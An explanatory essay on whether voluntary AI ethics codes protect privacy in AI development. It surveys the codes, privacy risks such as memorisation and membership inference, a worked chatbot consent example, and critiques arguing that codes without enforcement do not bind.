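# Ethical AI principles as a way to protect privacy in AI development

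## Why AI development and privacy conflict, and what ethics codes say about it

An AI ethics code is a published, voluntary list of principles for building and using artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups have issued hundreds of them, many between 2017 and 2019, and most include a principle on respecting privacy or protecting personal data. Supporters hope the codes will change what developers and companies do, so that AI development and privacy can coexist. The main objection is that nobody enforces the codes, so they may change little, at least in their first years.

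Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a medical record or a phone's location history. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. Data privacy concerns who may collect, use and share personal data, and how much control the person keeps over it. Data protection is a set of procedural rights to fair processing for specified purposes, notice, access, correction and deletion. Data protection rules do not apply to a body scanner that stores only anonymous scans, for example, because it holds no personal data, but the scan still intrudes on the person being scanned. Privacy also depends on context. Most people will share their location with a friend but would object to an advertiser having it.

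The data protection rules that matter most here are data minimisation, which allows an organisation to collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and purpose limitation, which bars it from reusing that data for an incompatible purpose. Both go back to the Fair Information Practices, a code for automated record-keeping that began as a US federal proposal in the early 1970s and now underlies most privacy legislation, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its drafters had government records in mind and assumed that the state had a legitimate need to collect data about citizens and should do so fairly. These rules work best when an organisation knows in advance what it will use the data for, which AI developers often do not.

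### How AI development strains privacy

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit a large body of examples. More examples have usually produced a better model. King and Meinhardt link the most significant improvements in AI up to early 2024 to very large amounts of training data, and they describe considerable pressure on companies to build massive datasets to stay competitive. They also note that some researchers have found trade-offs between quality and quantity, so more data may not reliably give a better model. If small, carefully chosen datasets were enough, much of the conflict with privacy would disappear. However, King and Meinhardt predicted a greater race for data than in the "Big Data" years.

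Data minimisation conflicts with this demand. A bank that builds a model to spot fraudulent card payments can at least try to follow the rule, since it needs transaction records but probably not its customers' religion. This is much harder for the developer of a general-purpose language model, whose purpose is roughly to answer whatever people ask, because almost any text might help. The rule excludes very little when the purpose is that wide, while a strict reading would demand a narrower purpose and rule out most of the project. Data protection law can still apply if the training data includes personal information, even though the developer may have no interest in the individuals concerned and the system makes no decisions about people.

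Much of the data used to train AI was first collected for another purpose. People posted photographs for their friends, or complained to a support chat about a late parcel. Purpose limitation restricts how far a company can turn such material into training data, but the restriction is somewhat flexible. European law recognises six grounds for processing personal data. Consent is the strictest, since a person can withdraw it later. "Legitimate interest", under which a company relies on the needs of its own business, leaves the most latitude. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about much of this reuse. A voluntary principle might help in those cases, because a company could decline a reuse that the law arguably permits.

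Training also leaves some individual records in the model, along with the general patterns it is meant to learn. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, reports that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and that they memorise more of the text that occurs often. Models also tend to memorise rare or unique classes of example, which makes members of minorities easy targets for an attacker. One attack, membership inference, tests whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on patients with a particular illness, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct the training examples.

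This makes deletion hard, and deletion matters because minimisation covers what an organisation keeps as well as what it collects. Removing a row from a database takes a moment, but thoroughly removing a person from a trained model means taking their data out of the training set and training again, which Oualha estimates would take months for a large language model. Removing the information directly from the parameters is difficult because they mix the whole dataset together. A method called SISA (sharding, isolation, slicing and aggregation) is designed to make deletion easier. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a sub-model on each, and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the sub-model that saw that person's record, starting from the last point saved before the record was added.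 Methods that need less computation only approximate the removal. Many developers also place filters between the user and the model, which make memorised data harder to extract but do not remove it.

Finally, people can lose privacy to AI without disclosing anything themselves. Oualha describes attribute inference, in which an attacker extracts characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity from a model, and notes that even innocuous queries to an AI system can expose a user's interests and habits to profiling. Data about one person is often data about others too. King and Meinhardt cite shared social media posts and genetic data, which can reveal biological ties and ethnic identity. A woman who sends a saliva sample to a DNA-testing company also discloses facts about her brother, who has no agreement with the company. The two rules protect him poorly. Minimisation limits what the company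 collects and purpose limitation holds it to the purpose it stated at collection, but the company collected nothing from him and stated no purpose to him. If it draws a conclusion about him by name, that conclusion is personal data and he has rights over it, but he can use them only if he finds out about it. King and Meinhardt argue that such harms accumulate across a society and that individual data rights alone cannot address them.

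The three main proposals for reconciling AI development with privacy are binding law, privacy-preserving techniques and AI ethics codes. Binding law, the most familiar, sets rules on personal data that regulators enforce with penalties, as under the GDPR. Privacy-preserving techniques include differential privacy and federated learning. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to a computation, such as the training of a model, so that the result is almost the same whether or not any one person's data was included. Federated learning trains a shared model across many phones or hospitals, each of which keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. AI ethics codes state principles and rely on developers and companies choosing to follow them. The proposals overlap, since a code may recommend a technique or tell its readers to obey the law.

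### Who issues ethics codes, and how many mention privacy

Codes of this kind are soft law, meaning they set expectations that no court or regulator can enforce directly. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of the field up to April 2019, found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. The rest came from research institutions, intergovernmental organisations, professional associations, non-profit groups, a federation of trade unions and a political party. The issuers include Google, IBM, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, the G7 leaders and the British House of Lords. In 24 cases the issuer was addressing its own people, such as a company's employees. Some of the 84 are discussion papers or reports rather than codes, so the survey covers slightly more than the definition used here.

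In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) later gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, nearly a third of them from 2018. They classed 98% as soft law. Companies and charities have no power to legislate, but even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Just 2% of all the documents offered practical tools for applying the principles. Both surveys lean heavily towards Europe and North America. Corrêa and colleagues found one document from Africa, and they suspect they missed others because of their search terms and because they were limited to five languages.

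Surveys of AI ethics documents differ on how common the privacy principle is. Jobin and colleagues found it in 47 of 84 documents, or 56%. Corrêa and colleagues report that a 2020 survey of 36 documents by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found it in 97%, which would be 35 of the 36. In their own survey of 200 documents, Corrêa and colleagues extracted 137 descriptions of privacy, so about 69% of the documents included the principle if no document supplied more than one description.

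Part of the difference between these figures comes from the choice of documents, so they don't show that interest in privacy rose sharply in 2020 and then fell. Jobin and colleagues searched link collections, Google and reference lists, and so included papers on quite narrow subjects, such as a German report on automated driving and a Finnish ministry's study of work and skills. Privacy is unlikely to be prominent in all of these. Fjeld and colleagues used a much smaller set and left out robotics and data science. Corrêa and colleagues deliberately included those fields, arguing that anyone who wants to know whether the world agrees should not select documents by their fame. A broader sample like this will tend to lower the percentage.

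The surveys also define privacy differently. Jobin and colleagues counted only references to privacy and to personal or private information. They classed consent, choice and self-determination under freedom and autonomy, and security under the avoidance of harm. A document that required consent before any data collection, but never used the word "privacy", could therefore be missing from their privacy count. Corrêa and colleagues define the principle broadly enough to include data minimisation, anonymity and informed consent, so they could have counted the same document. We could tell how much of the gap is due to this only by recoding one survey's documents under another's scheme.

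Even by the lowest count, most codes mention privacy, so the exact share matters less here than how they treat it. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents often leave privacy undefined. Where the documents suggest how to protect it, they point to technical measures such as differential privacy and data minimisation, to more research and awareness, or to legal compliance. They also leave open what to do when principles conflict. Developers who want to remove bias from a model may need larger and more diverse datasets, while respect for privacy means giving people more control over their data, including the power to withhold it. Many codes list both fairness and privacy, usually without indicating which should give way.

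### The wording of three privacy principles

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote one of the more detailed versions. The group published a draft in December 2018 and, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), delivered the revised *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* the following March after a consultation. One of the seven requirements is "privacy and data governance", which the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises as requiring AI systems to guarantee privacy and data protection throughout their lifecycle. The group treated privacy as a fundamental right and linked it to the prevention of harm. PANELFIT's *Privacy and data governance*, part of an online guide to data protection, reproduces the group's statement that preventing harm to privacy requires adequate data governance, which covers the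 quality and integrity of the data, its relevance to the domain where the system will operate, the protocols for access to it, and the capability to process it in a way that protects privacy. A developer can at least turn these into questions, such as who has access to a dataset and whether a data field is relevant to what the system does.

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is the first AI standard agreed between governments. It has no separate privacy principle. Instead, it lists "privacy and data protection" among the values that the people and organisations behind AI systems should respect, alongside dignity, equality, social justice, labour rights and several others. The same principle mentions risks from uses "outside of intended purpose", but this phrase refers to uses of the AI system,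 so it is not a purpose limitation on the data that went into it. The AI principles don't set out limits on data collection and use, partly because the OECD intends the Recommendation to complement its existing privacy standards. Those standards date back to 1980 and, as King and Meinhardt describe them, already include such limits.

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) states in a single sentence that AI systems should "respect and uphold privacy rights and data protection" and keep data secure. A short explanation calls for proper governance of all data that an AI system uses or generates, including "appropriate data anonymisation", and for regular checks that the connection between data and the inferences drawn from it is sound. The mention of inferences is welcome, but an accurate inference that somebody is pregnant or ill may reveal exactly what that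 person wanted to keep private. The text does not specify which inferences developers should avoid drawing.

When the principles appeared, the Australian consultancy Salinger Privacy (2019) dismissed them as "motherhood statements" and called them valueless and obvious. The criticism is harsh but, for the sentence taken alone, hard to rebut. An engineer who wants to train a model on five years of old customer-support chats could read all three passages and conclude in good faith that she may, or that she may not, because none of them contains a retention period, a threshold or a ban on a particular use.

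A vague principle can still lead to more specific requirements. The Australian Government's *Privacy protection and security*, a checklist for public agencies built on the same principle, requires officials to say whether any collection, use or disclosure of personal information is "necessary, reasonable and proportionate" for their project, and whether the project has undergone a privacy assessment, and to explain their answers. An official in the engineer's position would have to write a justification that a colleague or auditor might later read. For industry, the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) develops the eight principles and an earlier voluntary standard into six practices, such as deciding who is accountable and maintaining human control. None of the six headings mentions privacy, although the government describes the guidance as still aligned with the 2019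 principles.

### The claim under test

The case for AI ethics codes as a protection for privacy rests on the claims that codes can change practice and that they may not do so in the short term. These claims need separate evidence. The short term here means the first few years after an organisation adopts a code and before law, binding standards or professional sanctions back it. Both claims can be true, because a code might leave conduct unchanged for years and still shape the law or professional norms that eventually change it. Codes might also never change anything, or some might work quickly on their own.

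Practice here means what developers and companies do with personal data, not what they say or believe. A company changes its practice if it decides not to collect a dataset, deletes chat logs after thirty days when it used to keep them for good, asks people to opt in to training where it used to enrol them by default, strips names and addresses from a training set, or holds back a product because of what it would reveal about people. Publishing a code does not count. Neither does appointing an ethics board or running a survey in which developers say privacy matters to them, though either might come before a real change. The change also has to be big enough to matter to the people whose data is at stake, so rewording a privacy notice without changing what happens to the data does not count.

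The evidence must also show that the code caused the change in conduct. Much of the obvious evidence is weak on this point because the GDPR took effect in 2018, the same year in which Corrêa and colleagues found the largest number of new ethics codes. A European company that adopted a code that year and then cut back its data collection may have been following the code or complying with the law. The most useful evidence will therefore come from settings that separate the two: experiments in which only some developers see a code, commitments that go beyond what the law already required, and cases where a company kept or broke a promise that no regulator enforced.

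## The case that ethics codes can change how AI is built

Most defenders of AI ethics codes concede that a list of principles does little by itself. They defend codes as a starting point for reviews, standards, product rules and habits of thought that would be harder to build from nothing. Much of *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) is about what principles fail to do, but the paper also credits them with condensing difficult questions into a few points that people from different professions can understand and agree on. Values such as privacy can then carry more weight when institutions make decisions, and the principles can become the basis for professional rules, technical standards and regulation.

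Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, responds to Luke Munn, who had called AI ethics useless. Munn argued that the principles are meaningless, that nobody enforces them and that the technology industry has a toxic culture. Lundgren grants that some codes deserve this criticism, but accuses Munn of picking the bad ones. Most AI codes were about five years old or younger when Lundgren wrote, and he says they are in their "methodological adolescence", meaning that their authors are still learning how to write them. That was a reasonable excuse in 2023, but it gets weaker as the codes get older.

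### How a code could change practice

Ethics codes may change how developers think and talk. *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) cites Elizabeth Seger's view that codes should nurture a culture of responsibility among AI developers. Seger, who takes medicine as her model, accepts that broad principles give little specific guidance, but argues that they still influence which problems developers notice and which solutions they consider. A developer who thinks mainly about efficiency and scale will probably design a diagnostic system differently from one who also considers whom it might exclude. The exact wording of the principles matters little so long as developers keep discussing them. Shared values can also guide decisions that no rule covers, and they make people more willing to follow the rules that exist. Someone who believes in privacy will do an impact assessment properly instead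 of filling in the minimum. Seger therefore wants principles to supplement regulation, not replace it. Cultures change slowly, though, so her argument gives little reason to expect results soon.

A code also gives individual employees a standard to cite when they object. If an engineer tells her manager that a dataset breaks the company's published privacy principle, and not just that it makes her uncomfortable, he has to explain why the dataset complies. Such an objection can work quickly, but only if staff know the code and someone with authority over the dataset has to answer them.

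Ethics codes can also change how AI is built by supporting reviews and impact assessments. A privacy team that wants two weeks to examine a dataset needs a reason for the delay, and a privacy principle gives it one. Some codes require the assessment. Lundgren draws most of his examples from the guidelines of a research project called SHERPA, which turn seven principles into more than 70 requirements. One requirement calls for precise descriptions of people's responsibilities for information use, security and privacy. (Lundgren co-wrote the guidelines, so they are not a random sample of what codes contain.) An assessment has more effect if it begins before the team collects any data, because it can then change what the team collects. If it begins a week before launch, it will mostly change the wording of the privacy notice. The reviewers also need the power to send a project back.

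Ethics codes can guide decisions that the law does not cover or leaves unclear. In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi used the term "soft ethics" for what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with existing rules. He applied the idea to the GDPR, which has 99 articles and 173 recitals (non-binding passages that help courts interpret the articles) but still leaves grey areas, especially when technology changes quickly. Whether a company can rely on "legitimate interest" to reuse old customer data for training seems to be one such grey area, and a privacy principle gives the company a reason to choose the more protective reading.

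Floridi thought that soft ethics, which means going beyond legal compliance, suits only places where the law is already morally sound. He considered it the wrong approach where a government disregards human rights or the law itself needs to change, and he thought that really only the European Union met the conditions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that codes will stand in for missing laws, as Yilma points out they still do in countries without AI legislation. Floridi later became more pessimistic even about Europe. In *The End of an Era* (2021), he concluded that self-regulation had been worth trying but had not worked, and that law should replace it. He kept a smaller role for soft ethics where the law is absent or ambiguous, and where a company wants to do more than a good law requires.

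A published code is also a promise that journalists, customers and former employees can quote back at the company. This puts pressure on the company only if the promise is specific enough to break. Whittlestone and colleagues point to industry pledges not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, which are specific enough to hold people to account, although they concern a single sector and many people reject them. A company takes much less risk by publishing "We respect your privacy" than "we train on your conversations only if you opt in", because hardly any practice plainly contradicts the first statement. Outsiders also need a way to find out what the company does, which is difficult because training happens out of sight. Lundgren suggests that companies could make legally binding announcements that they follow a given code, which would expose them to liability if they didn't.

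Finally, a code may influence people who can take their money or labour elsewhere. Lundgren argues that if a company states the choices it has made, users can decide whether they want a product built on them. He admits that this is an imperfect fix when the available products are similar. A hospital buying a chatbot for its staff can compare suppliers and write the privacy promise into the contract, but someone using a free app at home can do little except stop using it. A job applicant with several offers can choose the employer with the better code, but she can't check whether the employer follows it until she starts work.

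Ethics codes appeal to investors mostly as a way to lower risk. Floridi argues that soft ethics helps a company find uses of data that the public will accept and avoid expensive mistakes, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He concludes that "those who spend more spend less". That is true only if a scandal would cost the company more than the data is worth, and a company that expects nobody to find out may decide to take the risk.

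As evidence that self-certification can work, Lundgren cites the CE marking, a symbol on products sold in Europe that indicates conformity with EU safety and other standards. He says manufacturers certify the products themselves. But the comparison overstates the case for ethics codes, because law sets the requirements for the CE marking and national authorities can take unsafe products off the market.

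### Stating the tensions openly

A company with a privacy principle usually has other principles that conflict with it. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that agreeing on a list of principles can look like settling a debate about AI when it has only postponed it. They want people who work on AI ethics to focus on tensions, which are conflicts where getting more of one value seems to require giving up some of another. The first of their four central examples is the tension between using data to improve services and respecting people's privacy and autonomy. Google DeepMind faced this tension when it worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London to diagnose acute kidney injury earlier, a project that depended on patients' data.

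They give four reasons for stating such tensions openly. Working through concrete cases connects principles to decisions, and lessons from several cases can inform standards. Stating the tensions also exposes differences in values that are easy to miss when people use the same word, since more individualist cultures may give personal privacy more weight than collectivist ones do. It helps researchers see where a new technique could reduce the conflict. It also helps identify what is still unknown, such as the drawbacks of the best privacy techniques or which trade-offs the people affected would accept.

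How to resolve a tension between two values depends on its source. In a strict trade-off, more of one value always means less of the other, so somebody has to choose. Whittlestone and colleagues regard this as a political choice that needs extensive public engagement, because a cost-benefit calculation can hide value judgements. Other tensions exist only because of current technology or institutions. An organisation can then delay the product and invest in research that might remove the conflict, but it still faces the trade-off if it wants to launch now.

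Lundgren adds that many products would work well without surveillance of their users, and that privacy conflicts instead with the way the company makes money, for instance through personalised advertising. Needing data to improve a service and needing it to sell advertisements involve very different tensions, but a company may well prefer to give the first reason publicly when the second is true. Whittlestone and colleagues give good reasons for companies to be candid, but nothing in their proposal would make a reluctant company disclose its real reason.

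### From a privacy principle to a decision about users' conversations

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with several million users, and its published ethics code includes the sentence "We respect our users' privacy." The model's developers want to train the next version on users' conversations, because these show where the current version fails. The company has to decide whether to allow it.

The Dutch research institute Delft Design for Values (2018) describes a method for turning values into designs, Ibo van de Poel's "value hierarchy". Designers translate a value into norms, then the norms into design requirements. In one of his examples, a chicken farm, the value might be animal welfare, the norm enough living space, and the requirement a minimum floor area for each hen. The chatbot company needs to follow the same steps and a few more.

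The principle prompts the team to consider privacy when it might otherwise treat users' chatbot conversations as just another dataset. But it rules out very little. One manager could propose asking every user for permission, another could propose enrolling everyone and removing their names, and a third might think a paragraph in the terms of service is enough. Each could sincerely claim to respect privacy. The tension is between a better chatbot for all users and each user's control over what she typed, which may include details about her marriage.

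Suppose the company adopts a rule of opt-in consent, under which it trains on a conversation only if the user has agreed beforehand. Choosing this rule settles most of the ethical question, because it forbids the other two proposals. But the company gets less data, and that data may be skewed because people who ask about illness or debt may be less likely to agree. The model may then improve least on those subjects. A user's consent also doesn't protect other people the user mentions, such as a sister whose divorce the user describes, so the company might need a second rule on removing their details.

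A product requirement turns the rule into a choice that users can see. The setting is off by default, the request for permission appears separately from the terms of service, and refusing takes no more effort than agreeing. Designers also have to check for other ways that data can reach training. Many chatbots have a button for rating an answer, and if clicking it sends the whole conversation to the training team, the setting must apply there too. Users should be able to change their minds, but removing someone's data from a model that has already learned from it is slow and expensive, so designers have to explain on the screen that withdrawal applies only to future training.

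The company's software then has to apply the user's choice. Engineers attach a record of the user's current decision to every stored conversation, and the program that assembles the training set includes only conversations with a recorded yes. Compliance then no longer depends on every engineer remembering the rule under deadline pressure. The control also has to cover copies, such as the conversations that the customer-support team exported last spring.

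Staff could test the control by opening a hundred accounts with the setting off and a hundred with it on, and typing a different invented sentence into each. They would then assemble the training set and search it for all 200 sentences. The search should find every sentence from the "on" accounts and none from the "off" accounts. If any "on" sentences are missing, the search itself may be broken. This requirement easily meets Lundgren's standard for workability, which is that people with no training in ethics can determine whether a product complies.

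The last step is to name a person, such as the head of privacy, who must sign off before the new version can launch. If the test finds eleven forbidden sentences on the Thursday before a Monday launch, that person needs the authority to postpone it and some protection from the executive whose bonus depends on launching on time. A failed test then has a consequence, although the company can still overrule or replace the person. This is therefore not enforcement, which requires a check by someone other than the company that made the promise.

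The company's code supplied only the principle. A more detailed code could have supplied the opt-in rule and the duty to name a responsible person, and the SHERPA guidelines show that codes can be about that detailed. No general code could supply the control or the test, because they depend on how the company stores its data. Lundgren thinks codes shouldn't specify them, since a code tied to one technical solution would keep developers from using better ones. Leaving out the engineering is therefore a minor fault in a code. Leaving out the rule is more serious, because the company decides what users are entitled to when it sets the rule. Few codes come with practical tools, so a company that adopts a typical one still has to do most of this work itself.

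Even then, the code may not be the reason the company chose opt-in consent. The company might have feared a regulator or bad press, and the later steps would look the same.

### How far the answer to the charge of vagueness reaches

Defenders of principles argue that the vagueness critics see as a defect is inherent in what principles do. Yilma cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that principles prescribe highly unspecified actions and provide the background for interpreting more definite rules. The bioethicist Tom Beauchamp calls this generality "no imperfection in principles" and holds their users responsible for applying them. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, conclude that the charge of vagueness is a reason to specify principles, which means narrowing a norm until it gives definite requirements in a particular setting.

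They then attempt this for chatbots that behave like companions. They start from seven principles and set out requirements for situations in which a user may come to harm, such as when a chatbot's agreement is strengthening a delusion. Several of these requirements concern privacy. A chatbot should infer only what it needs to respond well. For example, it doesn't need to establish that a user has psychosis to recognise that endorsing his belief in a conspiracy against him would be unsafe. Any judgement about the user's state should also expire rather than become a permanent label. A developer could design a memory system around those two requirements. This shows that careful authors can turn principles into specific requirements, but not that companies do so.

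Disagreement about what privacy means is a harder problem, and Lundgren suggests three ways around it. Those writing a code can borrow an existing framework such as the GDPR, adopt whichever conception of privacy is strictest in the situation, or require each organisation to write a data protection policy, safeguard its enforcement and let outsiders see it. All three would make a code more definite, but borrowing from the GDPR adds little where the GDPR already applies, and the strictest conception might forbid training on conversations altogether. Even the guidelines he prefers are uneven. The SHERPA requirement for precise descriptions of responsibilities also includes a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", which is so vague that a company is unlikely to conclude it has fallen short.

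Defenders can also argue that general wording doesn't make a norm useless, because much of European technology law is worded generally too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes two phrases from the EU's AI Act that contain neither a number nor a method. The Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and it requires developers to examine training data "in view of possible biases".

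This is a good reply to the claim that general terms can never guide conduct, but it is a weaker defence of voluntary codes, because courts can settle what a statute means. If a company and a regulator disagree about "sufficiently transparent", the company has to accept the court's decision, and such decisions gradually make the phrase more precise for other companies. A company that adopts a voluntary code usually interprets it too, and can loosen its interpretation when it wants to use an attractive dataset.

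*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), which considers some of Munn's criticisms unfair, observes that people follow rules but weigh principles against each other. That is probably how principles work, but it means the chatbot company can enrol every user by default and report that it weighed privacy carefully and found product quality mattered more. If the company wrote down the tension between privacy and product quality, as Whittlestone and colleagues recommend, others could at least dispute how it weighed them.

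Some defenders would therefore have someone other than the company interpret the principles. For military AI, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, propose that an independent ethics board, with members from several interested groups, should interpret the principles and derive specific criteria from them. Yilma argues more generally that AI principles will have no meaningful effect on policy or industry without a lasting institutional process to clarify and sustain them. Such bodies might still be needed even if the principles were drafted in more detail. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, examines the challenge to fully specified principles from the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that no set of rules can capture everything that matters morally in every case. If the thesis is right, the chatbot company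 will eventually meet a case that its opt-in rule doesn't settle, such as the sister's divorce, and someone will have to use their judgement.

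## The case that codes without enforcement do not bind

A company can rewrite its own code whenever it likes, so the chatbot company could get its opt-in rule, its tests and its sign-off right and still drop all three next year. Critics conclude that codes are ineffective, and that a company that adopts one goes on treating personal data much as it would have anyway. They also make the stronger claim that codes do harm, because a government may put off passing laws when it sees that an industry already has many ethics codes.

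Showing that codes are ineffective requires evidence about developers and companies, while showing that they delay legislation requires evidence about legislators. The two claims are also in some tension, because a code that influences nobody can't delay a law. Both can be true only if codes influence legislators more than developers, which is plausible. Enforcement might make an ineffective code effective, but if codes keep laws from being made, the public may be better off without them.

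### What medicine has and AI development lacks

The fullest argument that these codes are ineffective compares AI development with medicine. AI codes have largely converged on principles that resemble those of classic medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The medical principles have shaped how doctors work, and Seger had this precedent in mind when she hoped for a culture of responsibility among AI developers. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the principles succeeded in medicine because of supports that AI development lacks: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

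Doctors and patients share roughly the same goal, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders. No one in AI development has the patient's position, so the parties compete over whose interests prevail instead of working together. If a woman tells her doctor that she is drinking too much, the doctor needs the information to treat her and has a duty to keep it confidential. If she tells a chatbot, the company may want to keep the conversation as training data, which has little to do with her health. Mittelstadt accepts that data protection law limits what the company can do, but he calls the impact of such law variable and limited in scope. He also accepts that hospitals face commercial pressure, but strict regulation is meant to stop profit from overriding patients'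 welfare.

Medicine has also had a long time to work out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and was paternalistic. Later versions gave more weight to patients' autonomy, and the code is now highly detailed. Scandals forced some of the biggest changes in medical ethics. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on people, and the US National Research Act of 1974 followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

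AI developers come from many disciplines and share no common professional history. The two large computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt finds them short, theoretical and lacking specific advice. Developers also rarely meet the people they affect. A doctor who gossips about a patient may have to face her afterwards, but an engineer whose model reproduces somebody's phone number will probably never hear about it and may share the responsibility with a dozen colleagues. Mittelstadt cites research showing that professionals behave less ethically when they are far removed from their potential victims.

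In medicine, ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents from earlier cases put principles into practice, and doctors seldom reason from the principles themselves. AI developers have some methods for building values into a design, but researchers have tried them mainly in universities. Most of these methods bring values and affected people into the discussion but don't provide a way to measure how far the finished product reflects those values. Each step from a principle to a requirement also needs its own justification. Everyone agrees on respecting privacy, but that agreement doesn't justify deleting conversations after thirty days instead of ninety. Privacy is easier to put into practice than most principles because developers can use techniques such as differential privacy and federated learning. But with differential privacy, someone still has to decide how much noise to add,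 and since more noise usually makes a model less accurate, a commercial team has a reason to add little.

A doctor who breaches confidentiality can lose her licence, and her patient can sue. Software developers don't need a licence in most countries, so the most the ACM or the IEEE can do is expel a member, who can carry on working. Mittelstadt notes that privacy is a partial exception, because data protection law already covers some violations. That law helps the people whose data is at stake, but it does little to make the codes binding. Where the GDPR applies, the regulator enforces the GDPR, and a company's promise to do more than it requires often depends mostly on the company's willingness to keep it.

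The comparison shows that principles had a lot of help in medicine, but not that they would do nothing without it, and Mittelstadt claims only in his title that they can't guarantee ethical AI. He also cites more telling evidence on codes in general. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. The enforcers could presumably be an organisation's own managers, so a company that disciplines staff for breaching its privacy code might change its practice without any outside check. Internal enforcement works against a careless engineer but much less well when the managers themselves want the data, which is one reason Mittelstadt thinks AI ethics should deal with organisations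 and their business models as well as individual developers. He also suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

The medical history also partly supports defenders of codes. Doctors did not start out with all these supports, and today's detailed codes grew out of much cruder ones. But this took more than a century, and much of the progress came from laws passed after scandals.

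### Principles without sanctions

Hagendorff (2019) argues in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that ethics guidelines most often have no actual impact on decisions in AI. He relies partly on an experiment in which a code had almost no effect on developers' decisions. Ethics can be enforced only through damage to reputation and exclusion from professional bodies, and he considers both weak. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote that ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". Companies find ethics attractive partly because it is weak.

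Hagendorff compared 21 major guidelines and found that 17 of them discuss privacy protection, which tied with accountability and fairness as the most common topic. Researchers had also developed many privacy-friendly ways of using data. Yet he attributes the rapid progress of AI in those years to the large amounts of data, much of it personal, that companies gathered through social media, phone apps and connected devices. He concludes that the AI boom coincides with the arrival of a "post-privacy society". This is suggestive but doesn't test the codes, because most of the 21 documents were less than three years old and companies had begun collecting the data well before they were written.

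Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that words such as "privacy" hide incompatible goals. This objection goes further than vagueness. Adding detail can fix a vague code, but people who mean different things by privacy will add different details. The chatbot company's managers could disagree in this way about a single sentence. If three companies each understood a code differently and all signed it in good faith, a customer would learn almost nothing from their signatures. Munn suspects that good faith is often missing, because a company can define privacy to fit the product features and business goals it has already chosen.

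Munn also criticises Hagendorff for treating privacy and fairness as if engineers had solved them. That is a little unfair, since Hagendorff argued that codes favour topics with technical fixes, and he thought privacy was poorly protected in practice. But Munn is right that a technique serves only one conception of privacy. Differential privacy, for example, does not help a person who doesn't want the company to use her data at all.

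His third complaint is that the principles are "toothless". In 2019 Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review its projects against its AI principles, but the council would have had no power to veto a project.

Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, covers 634 voluntary, or "soft-law", programmes for AI published between 2001 and 2019. Only about 30% of them, or roughly 190, publicly mention an enforcement or implementation mechanism.

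The share with enforcement in the sense used here must be lower than 30%. *Soft law 2.0*, which describes the same database, shows that the mechanisms include staff training, internal committees and a dedicated budget. These may well help, but none is an outside check that carries consequences. However, an organisation may have a mechanism it doesn't publicise, and some of the programmes contain no promise that anyone could enforce. More than half are recommendations or strategies, and only 158 are sets of principles.

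*The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Molavi Vasse'i, 2019) reports that 21 of the 83 guidelines it inventoried were voluntary commitments, quality seals or something similar. Only three of those 21 mentioned any kind of oversight or quality control.

### When giving up data costs more than it earns

Companies might ignore an unenforced code even if they sincerely agree with it. Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots and share a market worth 100 million dollars a year. Training on customers' conversations costs a company 5 million a year in storage, security and staff. If only one company does it, its chatbot becomes better and takes 15 million in sales from the other. If both do it, neither gains an advantage. The numbers are invented, but they give each company the following yearly earnings in millions of dollars:

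| | Rival holds back | Rival trains on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 50 | 35 |
| Company trains on conversations | 60 | 45 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 10 million more by training on the conversations. The rival faces the same choice, so both train on them and earn 45 million each, although they would have earned 50 million each if both had held back. A code without enforcement does not change these earnings, so both companies could want a privacy principle that everyone follows, sign a code that contains one, and then break it. A penalty above 10 million would change the result if it were certain.

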